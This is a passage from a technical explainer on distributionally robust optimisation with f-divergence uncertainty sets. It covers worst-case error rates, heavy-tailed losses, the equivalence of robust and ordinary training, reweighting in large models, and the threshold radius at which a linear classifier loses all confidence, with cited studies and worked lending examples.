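until the radius reaches $1/p-1$. This is the small-ball formula again, since $p(1-p)$ is the variance of the loss, and here it stays exact all the way to 100%. For CVaR, the answer is $p/\alpha$ with a maximum of 1.

The following table gives the worst-case error rates of a classifier that is wrong 5% of the time.

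| Radius | KL ball | Chi-squared ball |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.01 | 8% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 17% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 20% |
| 1 | 56% | 27% |
| 2 | 82% | 36% |
| 3.00 ($\log 20$) | 100% | 43% |
| 19 | 100% | 100% |

At a KL radius of 0.5, no single example in a large data set comes near to dominating the worst case, but the guarantee is already weak. For a classifier with a 5% error rate, it ensures only that the error rate will stay below 38% under any distribution in the ball. At a radius of 3.00, it ensures nothing, because the ball includes a population made up only of the classifier's mistakes. The same is true for every classifier that is wrong at least 5% of the time, so classifiers with error rates of 5% and 50% have the same worst-case error rate, 100%.

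A more accurate classifier reaches this point at a larger radius. With an error rate of 1%, the worst-case error is 22% at a KL radius of 0.5 and reaches 100% at a radius of 4.61. The surrogate losses used in training can add another threshold, beyond which the best response is a classifier with no confidence in any label.

### How much one example can hold

Thresholds such as $\log n$ concern complete collapse, but one corrupt example with an enormous loss can determine the worst case with only a modest share of the weight. In a KL ball, the largest share $q$ that one example can hold satisfies the equation above with $p=1/n$. In a chi-squared ball, it is the maximum weight from earlier divided by $n$. The Burg entropy, $f(t)=-\log t+t-1$, is a third case. The limits at radius 1 are as follows.

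| Ball of radius 1 | 1,000 examples | 1,000,000 examples | Approximate rule for large $n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 3.3% | 0.1% | $\sqrt{\rho/n}$ |
| KL | 22% | 9.5% | $\rho/\log n$ |
| Burg entropy | 64% | 63% | $1-e^{-\rho}$ |

Collecting more data reduces the share that the worst case can give one bad example quickly in a chi-squared ball, very slowly in a KL ball, and hardly at all in a Burg ball. The difference comes from how fast $f$ grows. An example whose share rises from $1/n$ to $q$ has a weight of $qn$, so it adds $f(qn)/n$ to the divergence. For chi-squared, this is about $q^2n$, which soon exceeds a fixed radius as $n$ grows. For KL it is about $q\log(qn)$, and for the Burg entropy it is only about $q$, whatever the size of the data set.

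The shares in the table are upper limits, which the adversary approaches if one loss is far above the rest. Whether that happens depends on how fast the largest loss grows with the sample size.

### Losses with no upper limit

On a finite training set, the worst-case loss never exceeds the largest observed loss. If $P$ is instead a whole population whose losses have no upper limit, the worst case can be infinite. For a KL ball, the dual from the previous section gives the worst case as the lowest value of $\lambda\rho+\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_P[\exp(\ell/\lambda)]$ over all positive $\lambda$. If the expectation is infinite for every such $\lambda$, meaning that the loss has no exponential moment, the worst case is infinite at any radius above zero. If the expectation is finite for even one such $\lambda$, the worst case is finite at every radius.

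Losses without an exponential moment arise even in ordinary regression with squared-error loss. The squared error has an exponential moment if the noise in the outcome is Gaussian, but not if the noise has exponential tails, as in the Laplace distribution, because the chance that the squared error exceeds $t$ then falls only like $e^{-\sqrt t}$.

A power law allows an explicit construction of the offending distribution. Let the loss exceed $t$ with probability $t^{-a}$ for all $t\ge1$, where $a>1$, so that the expected loss is $a/(a-1)$. Let $G$ be another power law, under which the loss exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t$. The expected loss under $G$ is infinite. The density ratio of $G$ to $P$ at loss $t$ is $t^{a-1}/a$, and the average of $\log t$ under $G$ is 1, so

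$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\|P)=(a-1)\,\mathbb{E}_G[\log \ell]-\log a=a-1-\log a.$$

For $a=3$ this is 0.90. Mixing a small share $s$ of $G$ into $P$ gives $Q=(1-s)P+sG$. An f-divergence is convex in $Q$, so the divergence of $Q$ from $P$ is at most $0.90\,s$. A share of 1.1% therefore keeps $Q$ inside a ball of radius 0.01. The expected loss under $Q$ is infinite for any positive share, so the worst-case loss is infinite for any positive radius.

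In *What's in a ball?*, Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (2015) prove a general version of this result. If a distribution with heavier tails than $P$ is at a finite divergence from $P$, then every ball around $P$, however small, contains a distribution with essentially the same tail. Which tails the adversary can use therefore depends on the choice of $f$, not on the radius.

The chi-squared worst case is very different for the same power law. With $a=3$, the loss has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.75, so the worst-case loss in the chi-squared ball of radius 1 is $1.5+\sqrt{0.75}$, or about 2.37. Since $\bar\ell+\sqrt{\rho V}$ is an upper bound at every radius, the chi-squared worst case is finite whenever the variance is. CVaR is finite whenever the mean is, and for the worst 1% of these losses it is 6.96.

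With finite data, this appears as a training objective that does not converge as the dataset grows. Among a million losses from this power law, the largest is typically around 100. At KL radius 1, the adversary can give it 9.5% of the weight, so that one loss can contribute about 9.5 to the worst case, over six times the average loss. With a billion examples, the largest loss is around 1,000 and its maximum share is 5.9%, so its contribution can reach about 59. In the chi-squared ball, the contribution instead falls from 0.1 to 0.03.

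### Matching the divergence to the tail

Researchers in finance and insurance encountered this problem early because they often start from a fitted model with unbounded losses. Data on extreme losses are scarce, so they usually want the ball to include distributions with somewhat heavier tails than the model's, while keeping the worst case finite. Kruse and colleagues sort models into three classes and compare KL with the power divergences, which include chi-squared and whose $f$ grows like $t^k$ for some $k>1$.

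| Tail of the loss under $P$ | KL ball | Power-divergence ball |
|---|---|---|
| Light: Gaussian, exponential | Finite worst case; the ball includes much heavier tails | Finite worst case; only slightly heavier tails of the same kind |
| Intermediate: lognormal, Weibull with shape below 1 | Infinite worst case at every radius | Finite worst case; only slightly heavier tails of the same kind |
| Power law | Infinite worst case at every radius | Finite worst case if $k$ suits the tail; the ball includes some heavier power laws |

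Chi-squared is a simple example of how restrictive the power divergences are. Around a Gaussian distribution, a chi-squared ball of any radius excludes every centred Gaussian with at least twice the variance and every distribution with exponential or heavier tails. Around a power law with exponent $a$, it can include another power law only if that law's exponent is above $a/2$. In the example above, $a=3$, so the ball excludes $G$, whose exponent of 1 is below $3/2$.

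Kruse and colleagues therefore recommend KL for light tails and a power divergence for power laws. Neither suits the intermediate class, because KL allows too many alternatives and the power divergences rule out power-law alternatives that an analyst may not be able to exclude using the data. Schneider and Schweizer worked on the same difficulty in 2015. According to *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (Birghila, Aigner and Engelke, 2021), Schneider and Schweizer derived bounds on the tail exponent within power-divergence balls around a Pareto distribution, the standard power law. They also proposed cutting off the model's tail at a high value, which makes the KL worst case finite. Kruse and colleagues object that the cut-off point is always somewhat arbitrary and that the truncated problem is awkward to compute.

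Their solution is a divergence whose $f$ grows faster than KL's but more slowly than any power. For one lognormal model, it behaves like $t\exp(\theta\sqrt{\log t})$ for large $t$, where $\theta$ sets the heaviest power-law tail the analyst is willing to consider. They tested it on a Weibull model of solar flares used to judge radiation risk to spacecraft. KL gave an infinite worst case. For a power divergence with $k=1.1$, they chose the radius that put the worst case 10% above the model's expected value. At a matching radius, the new divergence with $\theta=2.5$ gave a worst case about 44% above the expected value.

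The new function has to fit the reference model. *The Joint Impact of F-Divergences and Reference Models*, the published version of the work, proves that no single f-divergence is appropriate for every reference model. Switching to a Wasserstein ball does not remove the dependence on such choices. Birghila and colleagues show that, with the ordinary distance between losses, the highest probability that a Wasserstein ball allows for a loss above $x$ falls only like $1/x$. This holds for every power-law model they consider with a finite mean, however quickly the model's own tail falls.

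In *Constructing Uncertainty Sets for Robust Risk Measures*, Jin, Laeven and colleagues (2024) start the design from the dual, which uses the conjugate $f^*$. The worst case is finite exactly when the expectation involving $f^*$ is finite for some choice of the multipliers. They therefore choose a conjugate that grows slowly enough for the model's tail, then recover $f$ from it. This keeps the dual explicit, so an ordinary convex solver can handle it. A parameter controls how heavy a tail the ball admits, as $\theta$ does for Kruse and colleagues.

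The same condition rules out several familiar divergences. If $f$ grows only in proportion to $t$, moving a small amount of probability to an arbitrarily rare event increases the divergence by only a bounded amount. The Burg entropy, total variation and chi-squared with $P$ and $Q$ swapped all have this property. Jin and colleagues find that each of them, including those that prevent any example from losing all its weight, gives an infinite worst case for any model whose losses have no upper limit, even a Gaussian one.

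Jin and colleagues used simulated losses to show how the wrong divergence affects estimates from finite samples. The losses followed a power law with exponent 2, and the true average of the worst 2.5% was 12.6. A sample of 1,000 losses gave an estimate of 9.8. With a power divergence ($k=3$), a radius of 0.007 was enough to raise the worst case above the true value. They then fixed the radius at 0.02 and compared this divergence with KL on samples of 500 to 6,000 losses. The worst-case values ranged from 8.7 to 26.6 with the power divergence and from 9.6 to 44.0 with KL.

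The gap widened when they sampled the tail more heavily and reweighted the samples to correct for this. The power-divergence values settled between 23.8 and 34.0, while the KL values ranged from 107 to 71,323. The true KL worst case is infinite, so each finite value mainly reflected the size of the largest losses in that sample.

Even a finite worst case can be hard to estimate from data. For an $f$ that grows like $t^k$ and a fixed radius, Duchi and Namkoong show that the trained model's excess worst-case loss shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ if $k\ge2$ but only like $n^{-(k-1)/k}$ if $k$ is between 1 and 2, apart from logarithmic factors. Halving the excess takes about four times as much data for chi-squared ($k=2$) and eight times as much for $k=1.5$. This factor grows without limit as $k$ approaches 1, where the divergence becomes KL. Duchi and Namkoong also prove that no method can achieve a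 faster rate in the least favourable cases.

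## Why the robust classifier often matches the ordinary one

When the loss is the error rate, the usual measure of a classifier, DRO with a divergence ball ranks classifiers in the same order as ERM. Hu and colleagues proved this in 2018 and showed that weaker versions of the result hold for surrogate losses such as cross-entropy. Later work found that very large models can also end up the same under either objective, because they fit every training example.

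### The same ranking

Suppose a classifier has an error rate of $p$ under $P$. As in the previous section, the adversary raises the weight of every mistake by the same factor. Pushing the error rate up to $q$ in this way gives a divergence of

$$d(q,p)=p\,f\Big(\frac qp\Big)+(1-p)\,f\Big(\frac{1-q}{1-p}\Big),$$

and the worst-case error rate is the largest $q$ for which $d(q,p)\le\rho$.

Now suppose a less accurate classifier has error rate $p'>p$. For a fixed $q$, the divergence $d(q,p)$ that the adversary needs to raise the error rate from $p$ to $q$ is convex in $p$. (The second derivative of $p\,f(q/p)$ is $(q^2/p^3)\,f''(q/p)$, which is never negative, and the other term is convex for the same reason.) This divergence is zero at $p=q$, so it falls as $p$ rises towards $q$. If $p'$ is below $q$, the adversary therefore reaches $q$ with some divergence to spare and can push the error rate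 higher. If $p'$ is at least $q$, the adversary starts from there and goes higher still. Either way, the less accurate classifier has the higher worst-case error rate.

The argument holds until the worst-case error rate reaches 100%, where all classifiers tie. Below that point, the classifier with the lowest ordinary error rate also has the lowest worst-case error rate. Hu and colleagues conclude that a trainer who chooses the regularisation strength by worst-case error rate will choose the same setting as one who uses ordinary accuracy.

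Although the method is meant to protect vulnerable groups, its objective does not reward a classifier for spreading its mistakes across the population. Suppose two lending models are each wrong about 10% of applicants. One spreads its mistakes evenly, while the other is wrong about every member of a minority that makes up 10% of applicants and right about everyone else. In a chi-squared ball of radius 0.5, both have a worst-case error rate of 31%, because the adversary can increase the weight on scattered mistakes as much as on concentrated ones.

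Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) point out in *Boosted CVaR Classification* that, for CVaR, the ranking follows directly from the formula $\min(1,p/\alpha)$. The proof requires every example to have a loss of exactly 0 or 1, so they get around it with a randomised classifier, which picks one of several models for each prediction. Suppose five models are each right on 90% of examples, and no two of them get the same example wrong. Picking a model at random still gives an error rate of 10%, but it spreads the mistakes over more examples, so none has more than a 20% chance of a wrong prediction. At $\alpha=0.1$, the CVaR is 20%, compared with 100% for any one of the five models. On four benchmark datasets, an algorithm that builds such ensembles achieved better results on the worst-off examples than training a single deterministic model.

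### What a surrogate loss changes

The error rate is hard to optimise because it changes in jumps, so trainers minimise a surrogate loss instead. The usual surrogates, such as the logistic, hinge, exponential and cross-entropy losses, are classification-calibrated. This means that if the model can be any function of the features, minimising the expected surrogate loss gives the Bayes classifier, which picks the most likely label for each $x$ and therefore has the lowest possible error rate.

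Hu and colleagues analyze the worst-case surrogate loss under strong assumptions: the model can be any measurable function, the trainer knows $P$ exactly, $f$ is differentiable, and the calibrated loss treats the classes symmetrically. They prove that every robust solution then agrees with the Bayes classifier of the training distribution wherever the worst-case distribution puts weight, and that at least one agrees with it everywhere. With KL and bounded losses, every solution agrees everywhere, because the worst-case distribution never reduces an example's weight to zero.

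Of the 100 loan applicants with nearly identical files, five default, so the Bayes classifier predicts repayment. For the robust model to predict default, defaulters would have to make up more than half of these applicants in the worst case. But a model that predicts default has higher losses on the applicants who repay, so the adversary could raise the expected loss and reduce the divergence by moving weight back to them. It may push the default rate up to 50%, but it has no reason to go further.

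This theorem is less damaging than it sounds when only the features shift. The Bayes classifier picks the most likely label for each $x$ separately, so no other classifier can become more accurate than it when some kinds of applicant become more common. With an unrestricted model class and unlimited data, ERM would already be as accurate as possible on every group that the features identify. Improving accuracy for one of these groups can reduce it for another only if the model or the data are limited.

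For limited models and finite data, Hu and colleagues prove a different kind of equivalence. Every stationary point of the worst-case objective (a point where the gradient is zero) is also a stationary point of ordinary training with some steeper loss. A loss is steeper than $\ell$ if its slope equals the slope of $\ell$ times a factor $h(\ell)$ that is non-negative, not constant, and never decreases as $\ell$ grows. The result holds for any differentiable loss and any model, including deep networks, with a single real-valued output that is differentiable in the model's parameters.

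The derivation takes two lines. The adversary's weights depend only on the losses and never fall as the loss rises, so $r_i=h(\ell_i)$ for some such $h$. At a stationary point of DRO,

$$\frac1n\sum_i h(\ell_i)\,\nabla_\theta\ell_i=0,\qquad\text{which is the same as}\qquad \nabla_\theta\,\frac1n\sum_i H(\ell_i)=0$$

for a function $H$ whose derivative is $h$. The steeper loss is $H(\ell)$, and the closed forms for the weights show what it looks like for each set.

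| Set | Weight on an example with loss $\ell$ | Equivalent loss for ERM, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|---|
| KL | proportional to $\exp(\ell/\lambda)$ | $\exp(\ell/\lambda)$ |
| Chi-squared | proportional to $(\ell-\eta)_+$ | $(\ell-\eta)_+^2$ |
| CVaR | $1/\alpha$ above $\eta$, zero below | $(\ell-\eta)_+$ |

In binary classification, let the margin $m$ be the model's score multiplied by the label, $+1$ or $-1$, so that a positive margin means a correct prediction. The logistic loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. With KL and $\lambda=1$, the equivalent loss is $1+e^{-m}$, which is the exponential loss plus a constant. Robust logistic regression is then ordinary training with the loss that the boosting algorithm AdaBoost minimizes. At a margin of $-5$, the slope has a magnitude of about 1 for the logistic loss and 148 for the exponential loss, so one badly misfitted example can outweigh a hundred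 others.

Because $\lambda$ and $\eta$ depend on the solution, the equivalent loss is unknown before training unless the trainer fixes $\lambda$ in advance. A stationary point may not be the best model, but it is if the loss is convex and the model is linear in its parameters.

If the original loss is a convex, calibrated function of the margin, the steeper loss is also convex and calibrated as long as the adversary gives positive weight to an example exactly on the decision boundary. With KL, the adversary always does. With chi-squared and CVaR, it can give such an example zero weight, but only when all the weight is on misclassified examples. The uncertainty set is then so large that the worst-case error rate is already 100%.

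Hu and colleagues conclude that robust training with a surrogate loss still aims at the best classifier for the training distribution, and that the steeper loss does more harm than good by making training sensitive to outliers. They do not extend this conclusion to regression. If squared error is both the training loss and the test measure, lowering its worst-case value is a real improvement, although outliers remain a danger.

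### Eight datasets

To test this, Hu and colleagues trained linear classifiers on eight datasets, ranging from 748 blood-donation records to 70,000 images of handwritten digits (MNIST). They used cross-entropy loss, chose the regularisation by cross-validation, set the radius to 0.5 for both the KL and chi-squared divergences, and averaged the results over 50 random training-test splits.

The experiments compared ERM and DRO with a third method, in which the adversary can reweight only whole, user-specified categories. All examples in a category share one weight, so the adversary cannot give mistakes more weight than correct predictions in the same category. In the main experiment, the categories were the class labels. The experiments measured both the ordinary error rate and the worst error rate that any allowed change in the mix of categories could produce. The table gives both, in percent,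 for the KL divergence.

| Dataset | Ordinary error: ERM | DRO | Category DRO | Worst class mix: ERM | DRO | Category DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blood | 22.4 | 26.7 | 33.4 | 62.3 | 53.5 | 36.7 |
| adult | 15.3 | 15.4 | 18.7 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 19.1 |
| fourclass | 24.0 | 25.7 | 27.2 | 36.9 | 38.0 | 29.5 |
| phishing | 6.1 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 8.2 | 6.5 |
| 20news | 28.9 | 30.6 | 34.7 | 44.1 | 45.0 | 40.0 |
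| satimage | 25.2 | 30.8 | 32.2 | 39.5 | 47.9 | 39.6 |
| letter | 14.3 | 15.2 | 19.3 | 36.6 | 34.7 | 22.5 |
| MNIST | 10.0 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 14.4 | 15.9 | 13.8 |

DRO had a higher ordinary error rate than ERM on every dataset, so by the ranking result it also had a higher worst-case error rate over the full ball, which robust training is meant to lower. On satimage, a set of satellite images, the ordinary error rates were 25.2% for ERM and 30.8% for DRO, and the KL formula gives worst-case rates of about 73% and 79%.

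The optimisation itself had worked, since DRO lowered the worst-case cross-entropy loss on the same dataset from 2.54 to 2.15. The improvement in this surrogate loss did not carry over to the error rate. Hu and colleagues suggest sensitivity to outliers as the reason, but they did not test this by removing or adding outliers.

With chi-squared, DRO stayed much closer to ERM. Its ordinary error rate was within one percentage point of ERM's on seven datasets, and on satimage it was 26.7%, compared with 25.1% for ERM. A KL ball of the same radius allows more reweighting, so these results are consistent with a robust classifier that starts close to the ordinary one and gets worse as the ball grows.

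Category DRO lowered the error rate under the worst class mix on seven of the eight datasets with KL, and satimage was a tie. The reason is that its objective does depend on where the mistakes fall. If no category's weight reaches zero, the worst-case error rate in a chi-squared ball is

$$p+\sqrt{\rho\,\textstyle\sum_z P(z)\,(p_z-p)^2},$$

where $p_z$ is the error rate in category $z$ and $P(z)$ is the category's share of the data. With the minority group as a category, the lending model that spreads its mistakes evenly now has a worst-case error rate of 10%, while the model that fails the minority stays at 31%. Equalising error rates had a price, however. Ordinary error rose from 14.3% to 19.3% on letter and from 22.4% to 33.4% on blood.

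Hu and colleagues ran a further test on four of the datasets, merging the original classes into broader ones and treating the originals as hidden subcategories. On MNIST, for example, the classifier had to tell odd digits from even ones, and the mix of digits could change. DRO with KL did worse than ERM on both measures on all four datasets. Its error rate on the letter dataset was 28.0%, compared with 17.5% for ERM. Category DRO again had the lowest error rates under the worst mix, from 19.9% on MNIST to 50.5% on satimage. The comparison favours this method because its training used the same categories, divergence and radius as the test.

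### Where the theorems leave room

Two entries in the table go against the general pattern. On blood and letter, DRO had a lower error rate than ERM under the worst class mix, although the blood result varied widely between splits (standard deviation 10.6 points). Duchi and Namkoong's experiments with small chi-squared balls, described in the previous section, also improved accuracy on rare classes. These results don't contradict the theorems. The ranking result compares error rates, and the steeper-loss result links DRO to ERM with a *different* loss. If the model is limited, two calibrated losses can lead to different classifiers, and the proofs don't determine which will be better.

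Robust training can produce a more accurate classifier than ERM, as a small example shows. Suppose 90% of a lender's applicants have a clean record and repay, and the other 10% have a past default and default again. The model gives clean applicants a score of $\theta$ and the others $\theta-2.5$, predicts repayment if the score is positive, and can learn only $\theta$. Any value between 0 and 2.5 classifies everyone correctly. ERM with logistic loss gives $\theta=2.72$, because raising the large group's scores lowers the average loss even after the small group's scores become positive. It therefore misclassifies the small group, for an error rate of 10%. KL training with $\lambda=1$, which corresponds to a radius of only about 0.017, gives $\theta=2.35$ and classifies everyone correctly.

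The steeper loss helps here because the high-loss examples are valid and the model can fit them. If the 10% were clerical errors, the same change in $\theta$ would make the model reject every applicant with a past default, although they would all have repaid. DRO can therefore still lower the error rate, but the theorems imply that any improvement has to come from how the surrogate loss interacts with a limited model, since minimising the worst-case error rate itself gives the same classifier as ERM.

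### Models that fit every training example

In large networks, the robust and ordinary classifiers can also match for a different reason. A model with many more parameters than training examples can often fit every example's label, which brings every training loss close to zero. The average loss is then close to zero under any reweighting of the examples, so the worst-case and ordinary objectives are both near their minimum, whatever the radius of the uncertainty set.

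Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove that in several settings DRO does not lead to a better model than ordinary training, even though many models fit the training data perfectly and can behave differently on new data. They study every method that trains on a weighted average of the losses, whether the weights are fixed, as in importance weighting, or change at each step, as in DRO.

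The case of a linear model with squared-error loss contains the main idea. If example $i$ has a share $q_i$ of the weight, a gradient step with learning rate $\gamma$ changes the parameters by

$$\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t=-\gamma\sum_i q_i\,(\theta_t^{\top}x_i-y_i)\,x_i.$$

Each training step changes the parameters by a linear combination of the feature vectors $x_1,\dots,x_n$, so the total change from the starting point is also such a combination. If these vectors are linearly independent, only one reachable set of parameters fits all the labels. Training therefore reaches the same parameters under any choice of example weights that drives the training loss to zero.

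Suppose a linear model with three parameters is trained from zero on two examples, $x_1=(1,0,0)$ and $x_2=(0,1,1)$, both with label 1. Many parameter vectors fit both examples, including $(1,1,0)$ and $(1,0,1)$. But each step changes the second and third parameters by the same amount, so the only fitting vector that training can reach is $(1,\,0.5,\,0.5)$. Giving the second example 90% of the weight instead of 10% makes the model fit it sooner and the first example later, but does not change the final model.

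To guarantee that the training loss reaches zero, Zhai and colleagues assume that each example's weight converges to a positive value and that the learning rate is small enough. DRO with a fixed penalty coefficient $\lambda$ meets the assumption about weights if the losses approach zero, because the KL and chi-squared weights then all approach 1. With a fixed radius, the weights depend on the relative sizes of the losses and can keep changing however small the losses become. In linear regression this doesn't matter if training drives the worst-case loss to zero, because the average loss can't exceed the worst-case loss and training can reach only one zero-loss solution.

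The result extends to sufficiently wide, fully connected networks. The parameters of such a network move so little during training that it behaves almost like a linear model. Under the same assumption about the weights, the difference between the reweighted and ERM networks' outputs on any test point in the unit ball shrinks at least as fast as the width to the power $-1/4$. This holds with high probability over the random starting parameters.

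Mild regularisation does not change the conclusion much. If a wide network is penalised for moving away from its initial weights but still reaches a training loss below $\varepsilon$, its outputs differ from those of unpenalised ERM by at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$ in the limit of large width. In a demonstration on six MNIST images (five zeros and a one), ERM, importance weighting and a DRO method that reweights groups converged to the same linear model, both without a penalty and with a small one. They reached different models only when the penalty was large enough to keep the training loss from going to zero.

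### Classification in large models

Logistic loss needs a separate argument because it never reaches zero. Once a linear model classifies every training example correctly, its parameters keep growing without limit as training continues, and only their direction can settle. Zhai and colleagues show that if the direction settles while the training loss goes to zero and no example's weight shrinks toward zero, it is the direction of the max-margin classifier, which makes the smallest margin in the training set as large as possible, regardless of the example weights.

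Example weights eventually stop mattering because of the logistic loss's exponential tail. For a large margin $m$, the loss is close to $e^{-m}$, and a weight of 10 turns it into $10e^{-m}\approx e^{-(m-2.3)}$. Upweighting an example tenfold is therefore like subtracting 2.3 from its margin, which matters less as the margins grow. If the loss falls like $1/m$ instead, a weight of 10 is like dividing the margin by 10, and that effect doesn't fade. Zhai and colleagues therefore list losses with such polynomial tails among the ways to make reweighting matter in the long run.

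Their linear approximation breaks down for unregularised networks trained with logistic loss, because the parameters move too far. *Neural Networks of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) addresses part of this case by considering overparameterised networks whose output quadruples when every parameter doubles, such as a two-layer network with ReLU units and no output bias. With a loss that has an exponential tail, fixed positive weights affect the course of training, but the limit solves the same max-margin problem as without weights. This extends the analysis to a wider class of networks, but not to the changing weights of a DRO adversary.

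That difference matters for chi-squared balls and CVaR, whose adversaries give no weight to examples with low losses. Zhai (2025) explains in *Contextures* that giving an example zero weight amounts to deleting it, which can change the final model. But a DRO adversary deletes an example only while its loss is relatively low, and may bring it back later. The classification theorem requires every weight to stay above some positive level, so it does not cover this case.

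### Stopping early, or not fitting everything

All these results describe training that runs until the model fits the data. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, studied the earlier stages. They trained a small convolutional network on four classes of MNIST digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. They compared ordinary training with training that used fixed weights to favour the rare classes. Without reweighting, the network learned to tell the common classes apart by step 40, separated common from rare classes by step 150, and distinguished the two rare classes only at step 183. With reweighting, it had improved evenly on all four classes by step 70.

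A simplified model of the network explains the order of learning. The time it takes to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to how strongly that distinction shows up in the labels. If common classes have $R$ times as many examples as rare ones, distinctions among the common classes are about $\sqrt R$ times stronger, so with $R=10$ the model learns them roughly three times faster. Weights inversely proportional to the square root of class size even out the speeds, but the weighted and unweighted models finish at the same point. Reweighting can therefore produce a different model if training stops early.

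Early stopping has not made these methods reliably better, though. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that the methods can beat ERM on some easy tasks when stopped early, but they cite two large benchmark comparisons that found no significant improvement even with early stopping. They report that, according to one of those comparisons, earlier reports of success were due to poorly tuned ERM baselines.

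Reweighting also has a lasting effect if the model cannot fit all the data. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied a common shortcut in which the trainer keeps a large network fixed and retrains only its last layer on a fresh, limited dataset. Let $\pi$ be the rare class's share of the data and $\kappa$ the number of retrained parameters per example. For squared-error loss and two Gaussian classes, the weight on the rare class that equalises the two error rates is

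$$\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}+\Big(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}-1\Big)\frac{\kappa}{2\pi-\kappa}.$$

The first term is the ratio of class sizes, which is the usual weight. If the rare class makes up 20% of the data and there are five examples per parameter, the usual weight is 4, while the full formula gives 7. In experiments on CelebA photographs, smaller retraining sets also needed a larger weight on the rare class. As the number of parameters per example rises towards $2\pi$, the required weight grows without limit, and beyond that point no weight makes the two error rates equal.

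## Why a large ball can produce a classifier with no confidence

If a linear classifier cannot fit all its training data, the ball can be too large to be useful. Beyond a certain radius, the model with the lowest worst-case loss has every parameter equal to zero, so it gives every class the same probability for any input.

### When the zero model is optimal

In binary classification with labels $y_i=\pm1$, a linear model gives example $x_i$ the score $\theta^\top x_i$. The loss is $\phi(m_i)$, where $m_i=y_i\theta^\top x_i$ is the margin and $\phi$ is convex and has a negative slope at zero, as the logistic and hinge losses do. In logistic regression, the probability of the label $+1$ is $1/(1+e^{-\theta^\top x_i})$, so a score of zero means a probability of 50%.

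The zero model has a margin of zero on every example, so every example has the same loss, $\phi(0)$. For logistic loss this is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Reweighting equal losses leaves their average unchanged, so $R(0)=\phi(0)$ at every radius.

Now suppose that the ball contains a set of shares $q_1,\dots,q_n$ for which

$$\sum_i q_i\,y_i x_i=0.$$

Under such balanced shares, every linear model has an average margin of zero. If the model has an intercept, balance means that the two classes have equal total weight and the same average features. For any $\theta$,

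$$R(\theta)\;\ge\;\sum_i q_i\,\phi(y_i\theta^\top x_i)\;\ge\;\phi\Big(\theta^\top\sum_i q_i\,y_i x_i\Big)=\phi(0)=R(0).$$

The first inequality holds because the worst-case loss is at least the loss under any single reweighting in the ball. The second is Jensen's inequality, by which the average value of a convex function is at least its value at the average input. Therefore, no linear model has a lower worst-case loss than the zero model.

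The converse also holds. A convex function has its minimum at a point exactly when the zero vector is one of its subgradients there (subgradients extend the gradient to functions with kinks). At $\theta=0$ all losses are equal, so every reweighting in the ball is a worst case, and the subgradients of $R$ are the vectors

$$\phi'(0)\sum_i q_i\,y_i x_i\qquad\text{for all } q \text{ in the ball}.$$

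Since $\phi'(0)$ is not zero, one of these vectors can be zero only if the ball contains balanced shares. If it contains none, there is a direction in which a small step away from $\theta=0$ lowers the loss under every reweighting at once. The threshold radius is therefore the smallest divergence of any balanced reweighting:

$$\rho^*=\min_q\Big\{\frac1n\sum_i f(nq_i)\;:\;q_i\ge0,\;\;\sum_i q_i=1,\;\;\sum_i q_i\,y_i x_i=0\Big\}.$$

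The loss function does not appear in this formula, so logistic and hinge loss have the same threshold. Adding a feature can raise the threshold but never lower it, because balanced shares must then satisfy one more equation. With $K$ classes and cross-entropy loss, the same argument leads to a model that gives each class probability $1/K$.

### A feature that is right 90% of the time

Suppose the only feature takes the values $+1$ and $-1$ and agrees with the label in 90% of examples, and the model has no intercept. Then $y_ix_i$ is $+1$ for 90% of examples and $-1$ for the rest, so balanced shares put half the weight on each group. The cheapest way to do this is to give every disagreeing example a weight of 5 and every agreeing example a weight of $0.5/0.9$, or 0.56. The thresholds are

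$$\text{KL: }\;\tfrac12\log\tfrac{0.5}{0.9}+\tfrac12\log\tfrac{0.5}{0.1}=0.51,\qquad \text{chi-squared: }\;0.9\,(0.56-1)^2+0.1\,(5-1)^2=1.78.$$

For CVaR, the cap $1/\alpha$ must reach 5, which happens at $\alpha=0.2$. If the feature agrees with the label 99% of the time, the disagreeing examples need a weight of 50. The thresholds then become 1.61 for KL, 24.25 for chi-squared and $\alpha=0.02$ for CVaR.

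Confidence falls well before the threshold. For any positive $\theta$, the worst case raises the share of disagreeing examples from $p$ to $q$, the worst-case error rate calculated earlier for a fixed classifier. Logistic loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches the reweighted frequency, so the trained model gives its preferred label a probability of $1-q$ until that probability falls to 50%. *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy* (2026) proves that predicted probabilities also match worst-case label frequencies for the cross-entropy classifiers it studies.

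| Radius | 90% agreement, KL | 90% agreement, chi-squared | 99% agreement, KL | 99% agreement, chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 99% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 74% | 81% | 92% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 64% | 75% | 86% | 94% |
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 64% | 89% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 85% |
| 25 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Protecting a group requires much larger radii than these. For a group that makes up 10% of the data, the radius must be 2.30 for KL and 9 for chi-squared, and the equivalent CVaR fraction is 0.1. With 90% agreement, all three settings give the zero model. With 99% agreement, the KL ball still gives the zero model, while the chi-squared ball gives a confidence of 69% and CVaR gives 90%. The three sets protect the group equally, but the KL ball also contains reweightings that put much more weight on the 1% of contrary examples.

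Accuracy can stay the same as confidence falls. A model that gives its predicted label a probability of 51% classifies the training data just as well as one that gives the same label 90%. The low confidence matters to a lender that sets interest rates from the predicted risk of default. Once the ball's size passes the threshold, the score is exactly zero and the model gives both labels the same probability.

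### Separable data and flexible models

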